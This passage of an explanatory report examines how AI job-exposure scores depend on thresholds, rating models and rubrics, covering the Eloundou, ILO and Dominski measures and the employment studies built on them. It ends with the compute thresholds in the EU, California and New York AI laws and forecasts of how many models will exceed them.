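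The headline figures add another cutoff. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least 50%. These shares are weighted. Because an E2 task counts as half, an occupation can reach 10% with a fifth of its tasks in E2 and none that a chatbot could speed up enough by itself to count in full.

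All of these cutoffs are absolute. Researchers could in principle check whether a task meets the halving rule by timing workers with and without the model. Eloundou and colleagues instead had human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, estimate the time savings from written descriptions of the tasks. They acknowledged that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary and said they chose it because raters would find it easy to interpret. They also wanted a fairly high bar because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

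The weight for E2 and E3 is also a choice, and it has a large effect. Mouchel and colleagues kept GPT-4's original ratings, changed only this weight, and recounted the American workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. They found 5.5 million with a weight of zero, 36.2 million with a weight of a half, and 74.1 million with full weight. The middle figure is 27.7% of workers, and the lower headline figure of 19% appears to rest on the human ratings. The weight expresses how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much is right.

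The count rises unevenly with the weight, jumping from 10.5 million at a weight of 0.25 to 36.2 million at 0.5. A likely reason is that GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in E2 or E3. An occupation made up almost entirely of such tasks scores close to the weight, so it passes a bar of 0.5 when the weight reaches about 0.5. This is the clustering problem from the ten-occupation example, where many scores just under the bar cross it together.

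A count based on an absolute threshold reflects progress in AI only if someone scores the cases again. Researchers who apply the 2023 ratings to the 2026 workforce will get roughly the 2023 count, because the ratings still describe what language models could do in early 2023. The IMF's 40% stays the same because of how its cutoff works, whereas the 19% stays the same because it comes from old ratings. Newer models applying the same rubric produce quite different levels.

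### The ILO's averages and spreads

The ILO's 2023 study classified each occupation by both the average and the standard deviation, or spread, of its tasks' automation scores, as Pizzinelli and colleagues explain. It classed an occupation as open to automation if the average was high and the spread low, meaning that AI could do nearly everything in the job. It classed an occupation as open to augmentation, or help from AI, if the average was low and the spread high, meaning that AI could do some tasks well and others hardly at all.

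Under such a rule, a hypothetical job with five tasks scoring 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 looks like a candidate for augmentation, because its average is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.33. If AI improves and every task gains 0.2, the average rises to 0.6 but the standard deviation stays at 0.33. With fixed limits for "high" and "low", the job could leave the augmentation class, but equal gains alone would not move it into the automation class, because that requires a smaller spread. The spread shrinks when the highest-scoring tasks reach the top of the scale and the others catch up. After another gain of 0.2, with scores capped at 1, the average is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.23.

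The 2025 version draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and combines scores from AI models with the views of experts, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led trade partnership. It also has more classes: a chart by the lead researcher, Gmyrek, in *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* sorts occupations into "Not Exposed", "Minimal Exposure" and four rising "gradients" of exposure. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025) for a European Union website, reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure and 3.3% are in the highest class. The gradients therefore don't divide workers into equal groups, as quartiles would. The figures also show that the ILO found few jobs where AI could take on most of the tasks, which the IMF's two-way split can't show.

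### Quartiles and quintiles in employment studies

Researchers who want to know whether AI is already affecting employment usually need groups to compare more than they need a count of exposed workers. A common method is to rank occupations by an exposure score, cut the list into four or five equal parts, and follow employment in each. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the top fifth, or quintile, with data up to September 2026. It compares workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed jobs and in all the others. In logarithms, the measure is

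[ln(young, exposed) − ln(older, exposed)] − [ln(young, other) − ln(older, other)]

and the study tracks how far this has moved since before ChatGPT's release.

Suppose each of the four groups starts with 100,000 workers, and the number of young workers in exposed jobs falls to 90,000 while the rest stay the same. The measure falls by about 0.105, which corresponds to a 10% relative decline. Subtracting the change among older workers removes a slump that affects everyone in the exposed jobs, and subtracting the change in other jobs removes a general decline in hiring of the young. Either could happen without AI. But if AI cut young employment to 90,000 in both the exposed jobs and the other jobs, the measure would be zero. The design can show that AI has hit some jobs harder than others, but it cannot detect an effect that all jobs share.

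The study found a relative decline concentrated among the youngest workers. To compare industries, it calculated each industry's exposure from its jobs in May 2022 and used 2022 employment to determine the top fifth, so the cutoff is relative in 2022 and fixed afterwards. If researchers ranked the industries again every year, some would enter or leave the top fifth, and changes in employment would be hard to separate from changes in which industries were in the group.

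"The top fifth" can mean a fifth of occupations or a fifth of workers, and the two may differ widely. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, used medians across 754 American occupations to define two groups, one with hard working conditions and low AI exposure and the other with milder conditions and high exposure. Each group contains 286 occupations, but the first has 41.0 million jobs and the second has 54.5 million.

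### For and against relative groups

Relative groups are useful for comparing workers at one date because they always contain enough cases to study, whereas a fixed threshold can leave almost nobody on one side. For example, if E2 and E3 tasks get no credit, only about 4% of American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, and splitting them further by age and industry would leave few workers in each group.

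Relative thresholds also don't require researchers to trust a score's absolute level. A researcher may doubt that GPT-4 can tell whether a task would take 45% or 55% less time, but still trust it to rank a translator's work as more exposed than a roofer's. Ranks also let researchers compare scores with different units. The Felten score measures relatedness and the Eloundou score measures a weighted share of tasks, so no single fixed cutoff would suit both. Yu found a rank correlation of 0.85 between them across 780 occupations. A researcher who finds an effect in the top fifth of occupations by one score can therefore check for it in the top fifth by the other, though both scores rely on O\*NET and may share its errors.

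The main weakness of relative cutoffs is that nothing in the data determines where to place them. In the paper, from November 2026, Yu warns that they "have no natural boundary". The group with hard conditions and low exposure on both scores contains 31.6% of jobs when Yu cuts each list at the median, but 15.6% when Yu takes the top third for conditions and the bottom third for exposure. Using only one exposure score instead of both makes less difference. At the median, the group contains 32.0% of jobs with the Eloundou score and 36.6% with the Felten score. Yu describes the cutoffs as ways to form groups within the data, not as thresholds of harm or technical feasibility.

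Fixed cutoffs are also partly arbitrary, since a 50% reduction in a task's time isn't fundamentally different from a 40% reduction. But they refer to an amount of time saved, which a median doesn't. A ranking may be enough for a government to decide which workers to offer retraining first, but to decide how many retraining places to fund, it needs an estimate of how exposed jobs are, even a poor one.

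### Old scores in new studies

The IMF's estimates and the ILO's 2023 study are now mainly of historical interest, but the 2021 Felten score and GPT-4's 2023 ratings remain in use. Yu's paper combines both with an O\*NET release from August 2026. According to Mouchel and colleagues, a study of AI and employment by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, revised in August 2026, also uses the GPT-4 ratings. Lund and colleagues found the same ratings in research on Denmark and the United Kingdom, although the Danish team could study only occupations that match cleanly between the American and international lists.

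Reusing an old score can be reasonable. A study of jobs after 2022 can use a score from early 2023 as a fixed baseline that later changes in employment can't have influenced. But AI may have improved more in some jobs than in others since then, so the jobs that ranked in the top fifth in 2023 may no longer be the most exposed fifth.

A newer measure also uses the 2023 ratings. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic published an index of observed exposure, based on what people use the company's Claude models for. As Mouchel and colleagues describe it, a task scores above zero only if it passes two fixed cutoffs. It must appear at least 100 times in the sample of work-related use, and its 2023 Eloundou score must be at least 0.5. A task that passes both gets a score between 0.5 and 1, which is higher if people hand the work over to Claude rather than do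 it with Claude.

Both cutoffs can mislead as AI spreads. The first, 100 appearances, is about 0.0025% of the sample, which implies a sample of roughly four million. If a later sample were twice as large with the same mix of uses, a task that had appeared 60 times would appear about 120 times and start to count, although its share of use hadn't changed. Under the second cutoff, a task that GPT-4 placed in E0 in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it, so the index can't reflect AI's spread into work that seemed out of reach in 2023.

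## What appears when exposure is measured again with newer AI?

When researchers measure exposure again with newer AI, it may rise because AI improved. It may also rise because the model doing the rating gives higher scores than the previous rater, the researchers reworded the question, or the list of tasks changed. To isolate the improvement in AI, researchers have to keep the rater, the question and the tasks the same.

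Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, come close to measuring exposure again with newer AI. They had the same three AI models rate the same pieces of American work against descriptions of four generations of AI. Average exposure rose from about 12 points out of 100 to about 45. Their appendix contains good reasons to trust the rise more than the final score of 45.

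### Four generations of AI, one list of work

The four generations, or stages, are machine learning before generative AI, chatbots such as GPT-4, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and AI agents that carry out many steps on their own. Each stage has all the abilities of the one before. Dominski and colleagues described what AI can and cannot do at each stage, naming example systems but giving no dates. The raters get no other information about the stage. To match the scores with employment data, Dominski and colleagues assume that chatbots came into wide use at work in March 2023, reasoning models in January 2025 and agents in January 2026.

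The work consists of 19,281 tasks from O\*NET. Many of these mix different kinds of work, so Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, split each task into three to six subtasks and estimated each one's share of the time. It did this once, and every rater then used the same 99,157 subtasks at every stage. The raters were Claude Haiku 4.5 itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They answered three questions about each subtask:

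- What percentage of the time could AI save?
- Could AI complete the subtask alone to a professional standard?
- Does a person keep an advantage, because the subtask needs physical presence, personal trust, legal authority or expert judgement?

In answering the questions about time and completion, the raters also allowed for costs, regulation and how ready employers are. Weighting the answers by the subtasks' time shares gives three percentages for the whole task: A for time saved, B for work AI could complete alone, and C for work where people keep an advantage. The task's exposure score is

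E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

The researchers average E over the three models. They then score each occupation by averaging over its tasks, giving more weight to tasks that more of its workers say they do.

One of the tasks is preparing a tax return. Claude's ratings for it were as follows:

| | Machine learning | Chatbots | Reasoning models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: time saved | 21% | 38% | 48% | 55% |
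| B: completed alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| C: human advantage | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Exposure score | 14 | 19 | 43 | 72 |

The agent score is (55 + 80 + 80)/3, or about 72. Time savings grow steadily but account for only 11 of the 58 points that the score gains. The other points come from yes-or-no answers that flip. At the reasoning stage, Claude judged that people no longer had an advantage in gathering the documents, computing the tax and reviewing the return, which adds 20 points. At the agent stage it judged that AI could do those three subtasks and the data entry alone, which adds almost 27. (Talking to the client and authorising the return stay with people throughout.)

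Each yes-or-no question is an absolute threshold, so the score already contains cutoffs before anyone applies one to the results. This makes a score of 50 harder to interpret. Dominski and colleagues describe it as the point where AI could do about half of an occupation's work, but a task also scores 50 if AI saves 70% of the time, people keep an advantage on 20% of the work, and AI can't finish any of it alone.

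### The same scores under a fixed bar and a top quartile

The table gives the average score at each stage and the counts under two rules, a bar of 50 and a top quartile.

| Stage | Average occupation score | Tasks scoring 50 or more | Workers in occupations past 50 | Occupations in the top quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 12 | – | – | 25% |
| Chatbots | 27 | 8% | 2% | 25% |
| Reasoning models | 36 | about 25% | about 17% | 25% |
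| Agents | 45 | 41% | 47% | 25% |

At the machine-learning stage, only one worker in ten was in an occupation that scored above 21, so the share past 50 must have been close to zero. By the agent stage it was nearly half. The top quartile contains a quarter of occupations at every stage because of how it is defined. (It need not contain a quarter of workers. When the authors rank 451 occupations by how much their exposure grew, the top 113 employ 28% of the workforce.)

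The fixed threshold shows the rise in exposure that the quartile misses, but it distorts the timing. Chatbots raised the average score by 15 points but moved only 2% of workers past 50. Reasoning models and agents each raised the average by about 9 points, yet the share of workers past 50 grew by about 15 percentage points with reasoning models and by 30 with agents. Anyone who followed only that share would conclude that agents brought the largest advance and chatbots hardly mattered. With a threshold of 28, chatbots would have appeared to matter a great deal, because the share of workers reaching it would have gone from under 10% to half in a single step. The median worker's occupation scored 28 at the chatbot stage.

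Agents also moved many occupations past 50 because so many were close to it. Averaging task scores by occupation adds to this effect, because most occupations combine tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly, so their averages are closer together than the task scores. At the chatbot stage, 8% of tasks had reached 50, while 2% of workers were in occupations that had. By the agent stage, the share of workers was larger than the share of tasks.

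A top-tenth rule would have hidden an even bigger change than the quartile does. The cutoff for the most exposed tenth of the workforce rose from a score of 21 at the machine-learning stage to 66 at the agent stage. The gap between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles was 43 points at the agent stage, so the cutoff for the least exposed tenth was about 23. An occupation that scored 21 at both stages would have moved from the edge of the top tenth into the bottom tenth.

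As in the ten-occupation example, standardised scores show the rise in average exposure only if the baseline stays fixed. If researchers keep the machine-learning average of 12 and standard deviation of 7 as the baseline, the average occupation is 2.1 standard deviations higher with chatbots, 3.4 with reasoning models and 4.7 with agents. If they recalculate the baseline at each stage, the average is zero every time. Unlike in that example, the standard deviation also rises, from 7 points to 17, because exposure grew much more in some occupations than in others. It grew by 65 points for computer programmers and by 9 for dishwashers.

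### Why growth in exposure tracks AI use better than its level

Dominski and colleagues checked the index against a survey that asks American workers whether they use generative AI at work. The survey covers 141 of the occupations they scored, and the share of workers who said yes averages 45% and ranges from 5% to 87%. This share is uncorrelated with the machine-learning score (−0.01), but has a correlation of 0.40 with the chatbot score and 0.57 with both the reasoning and agent scores. It correlates more strongly with the growth in exposure, at 0.72 for the growth from machine learning to agents and 0.77 for the single step from chatbots to reasoning models.

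Suppose two occupations both score 50 at the agent stage. One already scored 30 before generative AI, because older software could sort its records and fill in its forms, and the other scored 10. Generative AI therefore added 20 points to the first and 40 to the second. The survey covers only generative AI, so subtracting the earlier score leaves the exposure relevant to it. The regressions are consistent with this explanation. The agent score alone accounts for 32% of the variation in use between occupations, while the growth in score accounts for 51%. When a regression includes both the agent score and the older machine-learning score, the machine-learning score has a negative coefficient, meaning that among occupations equally exposed to agents, those more exposed to the older technology use generative AI less.

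Growth tracks reported use better than this index's own levels do, but not necessarily better than other measures of level. The 2023 Eloundou score, which is a level, has a correlation of 0.74 with reported use. This is probably because its rubric, whether a language model can halve the time a task takes, was about generative AI from the start, so the score includes little exposure to older AI that would need to be subtracted.

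The jump from −0.01 to 0.57 also shows that relative thresholds can reveal some changes when researchers rate the work again. If every score had risen by the same number of points or in the same proportion, the correlation would still be −0.01. Generative AI changed the order of occupations, so a top quartile drawn from the agent scores is the same size as one drawn from the machine-learning scores but includes some different occupations.

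### What happened to employment where exposure grew most

Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, occupations whose exposure grew more showed no detectable difference in total employment or unemployment trends. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every extra 12 points of exposure growth (one standard deviation). The fall was concentrated among people without a college degree and in office and administrative work, particularly customer service. Unemployment didn't rise among young workers who already had jobs in these occupations, so employers probably hired fewer newcomers rather than dismissing people. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

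The 8% comes from the most recent comparison, and other periods and methods give 3% to 5%. Controlling for how common remote work was in each occupation, and how that changed, lowers the estimate to a little under 5% and makes it less certain. Agents had been in wide use for only two quarters when the data ended. Part of the gap exists because young people kept their jobs in healthcare and other in-person services, where exposure hardly changed. The method compares occupations with one another, so it would miss any loss they all shared.

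The paper's 2025 version reported lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in exposed occupations, and Lund and colleagues cited it as some of the first evidence that a regularly updated exposure score predicts job losses. The 2026 version attributes the unemployment and hours results at least partly to the uneven recovery from the pandemic, and finds the employment decline only among workers under 30. The authors had also rebuilt the score and added data and comparison periods from before generative AI, so the revision doesn't show that the newer ratings alone changed the results.

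### How much of the level comes from the rater

Dominski and colleagues also had a fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rate every task, but left it out of the score because its ratings were so much lower. At the agent stage, the average task scored 47.1 with Claude, 42.7 with Gemini, 40.9 with GPT and 27.3 with DeepSeek. The three-model average for chatbots was 25.5. If researchers had rated chatbots with the three original models and then switched to DeepSeek for agents, average exposure would have appeared to rise by less than 2 points over three years instead of 18, because the rating model had changed.

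This is a measured case of rater drift, and the drift can be larger still. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou rubric to three newer models and found a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, another 2026 exposure study, reports that these means ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels.

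Lund and colleagues take this spread as a sign that AI has advanced since 2023 and that the rubric suits GPT-4 in particular. However, the spread is weak evidence of progress because the three models are of roughly the same generation and rated identical tasks. A researcher who compared GPT-4's ratings with those of just one of the three could have found almost any trend. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin's team as warning that researchers can't update the scores by "re-running an old rubric with a new model" without adding a systematic bias.

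A fixed threshold can turn a moderate disagreement about average exposure into a much larger one about how many jobs exceed the threshold. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine language models to rate British jobs. Mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, so the highest average was about 1.6 times the lowest, but the share of jobs above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

Raters don't always disagree this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores how readily AI could learn an occupation's tasks through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Its three raters gave average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. Differences in the rubrics or the choice of models may explain why these raters were so much closer than Yin's.

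The level also depends on choices the researchers make, and none of the options here is obviously wrong. If the raters in Dominski and colleagues ignore costs, regulation and employers' readiness, the average task score at the agent stage rises from 43.6 to 55.4, which takes it above 50. If they rate each task as a whole instead of by subtasks, the averages drop by 2 points for GPT, 9 for Gemini and more than 14 for Claude.

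### A recount that can go up or down

When Mouchel and colleagues rated American work again in 2026, exposure at first appeared to have fallen, because their main index counts fewer exposed workers than GPT-4's 2023 ratings do.

AI did not become less useful in those three years. The newer index uses seven open models and a newer version of O\*NET, and its rubric describes a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Raters receive news and research passages about what AI can do and facts about each workplace. The rule for mixed tasks is also stricter. Raters must label the whole task by the part that takes up most of the time, so a small part that AI speeds up can't make the task exposed.

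Finally, the researchers weight the seven models so that their combined ratings fit how people use Claude as closely as possible. Only 7.6% of the tasks the researchers could match had measurable Claude use, so this weighting favours the model with the most cautious ratings. They try to correct for this by giving less weight to some of the tasks without measurable use, since those tasks may still suit AI. With so many changes at once, we can't tell from the lower count what effect AI's progress had.

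Whether the new index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the old one depends on how much credit is given to tasks that AI could speed up only with image handling or additional software that nobody has built yet. Both counts give these tasks half credit. If they get no credit, the new index counts more exposed workers.

A hypothetical example with two occupations of ten tasks each shows how this can happen. In 2023, raters judge that in each occupation a chatbot alone could halve the time of one task and that the other nine need extra software. In 2026, they judge that AI alone is enough for six tasks in the first occupation and that it couldn't halve the time of the other four even with extra software. In the second occupation, they judge that AI alone is enough for four tasks, one needs extra software, and five couldn't be done in half the time either way.

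| Credit for extra software | Scores in 2023 | Scores in 2026 | Occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.45 | Falls from 2 to 1 |
| None | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | Rises from 0 to 1 |

The later raters moved some tasks from "needs extra software" to "AI alone is enough" and others to "out of reach". If tasks that need extra software get half credit, the first change raises measured exposure slightly and the second lowers it. If they get zero credit, only the first change affects the result. People who want to know what AI can do for workers today have reason to prefer zero credit, while those planning for the next few years have reason to give more. An absolute threshold can't settle how much credit to give, even though its result looks like a plain count.

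### Rankings agree better than levels

The raters agree much more about which work is most exposed. In Dominski and colleagues, the three main models' task scores at the agent stage have rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with each other, and even DeepSeek's correlations are 0.80 to 0.83. For whole occupations, DeepSeek's ranking correlates at 0.97 with the ranking from the other three. Including DeepSeek in the average would lower the mean task score from 43.6 to about 39.5 but leave the order of occupations almost unchanged. The raters in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* also correlate at about 0.97 for occupations. Mouchel and colleagues found that giving their models the extra passages and workplace facts mainly shifted the level of the scores and did little to improve the ranking.

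The strongest argument for relative cutoffs in labour studies is that a top quartile contains nearly the same occupations whichever of these models does the rating, whereas the share of workers scoring above 50 can depend almost entirely on the model. For this reason, *Nine Raters, One Index* converts its scores to percentile ranks in every later analysis.

Rankings change somewhat when a new version of a model replaces an old one. *Nine Raters, One Index* compared five versions from OpenAI and three from Google. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the reliability of a single version's ratings was 0.84 for OpenAI and 0.75 for Google. Averaging the versions raised it to 0.96 and 0.90. A panel with one current model from each company would therefore miss the instability that comes from differences between generations.

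Agreement also depends on measuring the same thing. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Morgan Frank and others that compared exposure measures from the previous decade, some of which predate language models. The correlations between the measures were weak and sometimes negative. Yu standardises the Felten and Eloundou scores to compare them but cautions that this doesn't make them equivalent in the technology they cover.

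Small differences in the order can still change a study's conclusions. When Yin and colleagues used their three sets of ratings to estimate AI's effects on individual workers, the estimates varied 2.4-fold in size. Some of that could come from differences in scale, since each point seems to count for more when a rater uses a narrow range of scores. But a difference in scale can't reverse an estimate's sign, and the county-level estimate went from significantly negative to slightly positive (and statistically insignificant) depending on the rater.

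*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), an opinion piece by a member of the same team, warns that a worker who reads that an occupation is "highly exposed" may conclude that the job is in danger, and an official may send scarce training money there. The official can use a stable ranking to decide where the money goes, but the worker can't learn from it how much of the job AI can do.

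### What fixed raters and fixed tasks can't fix

Using the same raters each time removes a constant bias from the measured change. If a rating model scores every task 10 points too high, exposure rises from 22 to 55 instead of from 12 to 45, but the gain is still 33. In the method of Dominski and colleagues, a stage is only a written description, so a new rater can score the old stages too, and those scores can be used to calibrate the new rater against the old one. A new generation of AI requires one more description and another run on the same subtasks, at a cost of $50 to $150 per model.

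But the bias isn't constant. Of the three main raters, GPT gave the highest scores at the machine-learning stage and the lowest at the agent stage, and Claude did the opposite, so their ratings differ on how much AI improved as well as on its level at each stage. The raters' rankings of tasks also match less closely for gains than for exposure. The task-level rank correlations for gains between the machine-learning and agent stages average 0.76 to 0.80.

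Raters had instructions never to lower exposure from one stage to the next, and the researchers corrected any rating that broke this rule. The rule is reasonable when each stage includes the abilities of the last, but it means that only the size of the rise is informative, not its direction.

Even the size of the increase depends partly on how the researchers described each generation. They wrote that reasoning models "still require a human operator to drive the workflow", but that agents can carry out workflows independently. A rater that takes these descriptions at face value will answer no to the completion question for reasoning models and yes for agents, as happened with most of the tax return. More cautious wording about agents could have kept many tasks below 50.

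The raters also worked in 2026, so their training data may have included reports of where AI had changed jobs. The paper can't rule out hindsight, but it notes that the machine-learning score has no correlation with current AI use. One would expect a correlation if the raters were simply copying what they knew about that use.

Consistent ratings do not show that the scores match actual hours of work. Nobody timed accountants with and without an agent, and the researchers accept that there is no true value of exposure to check the ratings against. If all three models overestimate what agents can do in an ordinary office, their agreement will hide the error. The task list comes from a 2019 version of O\*NET, so it omits work that people took on because of AI. Lund and colleagues count twelve updates to O\*NET since 2023 that added, dropped or re-rated tasks. Using a newer list would reflect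 current jobs better but make the scores harder to compare with those from earlier years.

### Which uses of the 2023 scores still make sense

Lund and colleagues trace the 2023 Eloundou ratings through studies from 2024 to 2026 and argue that policy work keeps using them without the original warnings. Newer measures exist, but they circulate mostly among researchers.

To show how outdated the ratings are, Lund and colleagues compare GPT-4's score of 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the best models of 2026, which score 26% higher. The percentage means little because the index has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale, on which 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. The gap in points is more useful: about 33, which is more than one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But it doesn't measure exposure, since a large gain in mathematics may barely change how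 much of a receptionist's work AI can do.

How much the age of exposure scores matters depends on whether a study uses them to rank occupations or to count workers. Dominski and colleagues repeated their employment analysis with the 2023 Eloundou scores in place of their own growth measure. The estimated decline in young workers was about 10% per standard deviation instead of 8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The two measures correlate at 0.90 across occupations, so three years of AI progress changed little about how occupations compare. The similar result also suggests that hindsight in the 2026 ratings doesn't explain the 8% estimate.

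But the 2023 ratings can't show how many workers are exposed now. The 47% from the agent stage can't simply replace the ratings' headline figure of 19%, because it uses different questions and raters, and a score of 50 means something different. Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a count of exposed workers for policy should state the choices behind it, give the results under the alternatives and estimate it again as AI changes. They keep every model's output so that they can recalculate a headline figure with a different weight without rerunning the models. They also designed their index so that readers can compare any two editions task by task.

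## Do fixed compute thresholds still pick out the most capable models?

Fixed compute thresholds still identify the largest training runs but no longer reliably identify the most capable models. Unlike exposure scores, operation counts don't depend on a rater's opinion, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, and that some of those models had advanced the frontier. Forecasts from 2025 suggest that by the end of 2028 the same threshold will cover dozens of models that are far from the frontier.

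### What the laws say

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Publish a transparency report; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
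| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting |

The EU AI Act uses a fixed compute threshold as a proxy for a relative standard. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

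California defines a "frontier model" by compute alone. The definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. A later upgrade using 2 × 10^25 more would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make the upgraded model a frontier model.

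Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers who meet only the compute test have the lighter duty of publishing a high-level transparency report. Those who also meet the revenue test must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

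Several 2026 proposals would change or add to these rules. In November, California's governor recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027 on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, compares it with California's and New York's.

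### Why regulators chose compute

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for using compute partly because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. They also pointed to scaling laws, the regular statistical relationship between training compute and the errors a model makes when predicting text. They argued that compute is hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies.

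Prediction errors fall smoothly as compute grows, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, could do almost no arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A regulator can therefore use compute to estimate a model's general ability roughly, but can judge much less well whether the model can do a specific dangerous thing.

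Work after the main training run can also add a lot of ability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements were worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run. At those rates, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like an unimproved one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. California and the EU both count the extra compute, but it would add very little to the total in such a case, although reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training.

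### How many models will pass the thresholds?

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations, and two had used more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

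Their method starts with the world's total AI computing and works down to individual models. They had two estimates of how fast the total grows. The training data for 2017 to 2023 gave 6.3-fold a year, and an analysis of chip supply and use gave 3.4-fold. They gave the second estimate three times the weight of the first, which they acknowledge is a subjective choice:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1-fold a year

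They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.

The next assumption is the largest training run's share of the compute used for all released models. In past years this share was mostly between 10% and 50%, so Kumar and Manning sampled from a similar range, extended down to 5%. They also adjusted the range for later years because they expected more companies to train models at the largest scale.

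Finally, they divided the compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 the largest model in their data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations. Models within a factor of ten of that size used 90% of all training compute, or 1.22 × 10^26 operations. Subtracting Gemini Ultra leaves 7.2 × 10^25, enough for six more models averaging 1.2 × 10^25 each. Repeating this kind of calculation for each size range and year gives the number of models above any threshold.

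This last step explains why the counts accelerate. In the historical data, each tenfold range of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the range below it. Each model in the higher range also used about ten times as much, so every range contained roughly the same number of models. Suppose there are 15 new models a year in every tenfold range, and the largest run starts at 10^27 and grows fourfold a year. In the first year, one full range lies above 10^26, so 15 new models exceed that threshold. Fourfold growth adds 0.6 of a range each year, so the next three years bring 24, 33 and 42 new models above it. The running total goes from 15 to 39, 72 and 114, although the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 15 a year.

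Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) approached the problem from the other end. Epoch AI, a research organisation, first projected the largest run from spending on hardware, the price of chips and the length of training. It then used the historical pattern to estimate how many other models would fall at each size below it. The results for 10^26 compare as follows:

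| Forecast of models above 10^26 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's low and high figures come from scenarios rather than a confidence interval like Kumar and Manning's. Spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion in the low scenario and reaches about $1 trillion by 2030 in the high one. If Epoch AI's middle count grows by the same percentage each year between its two dates, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, which is well above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their range. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data.

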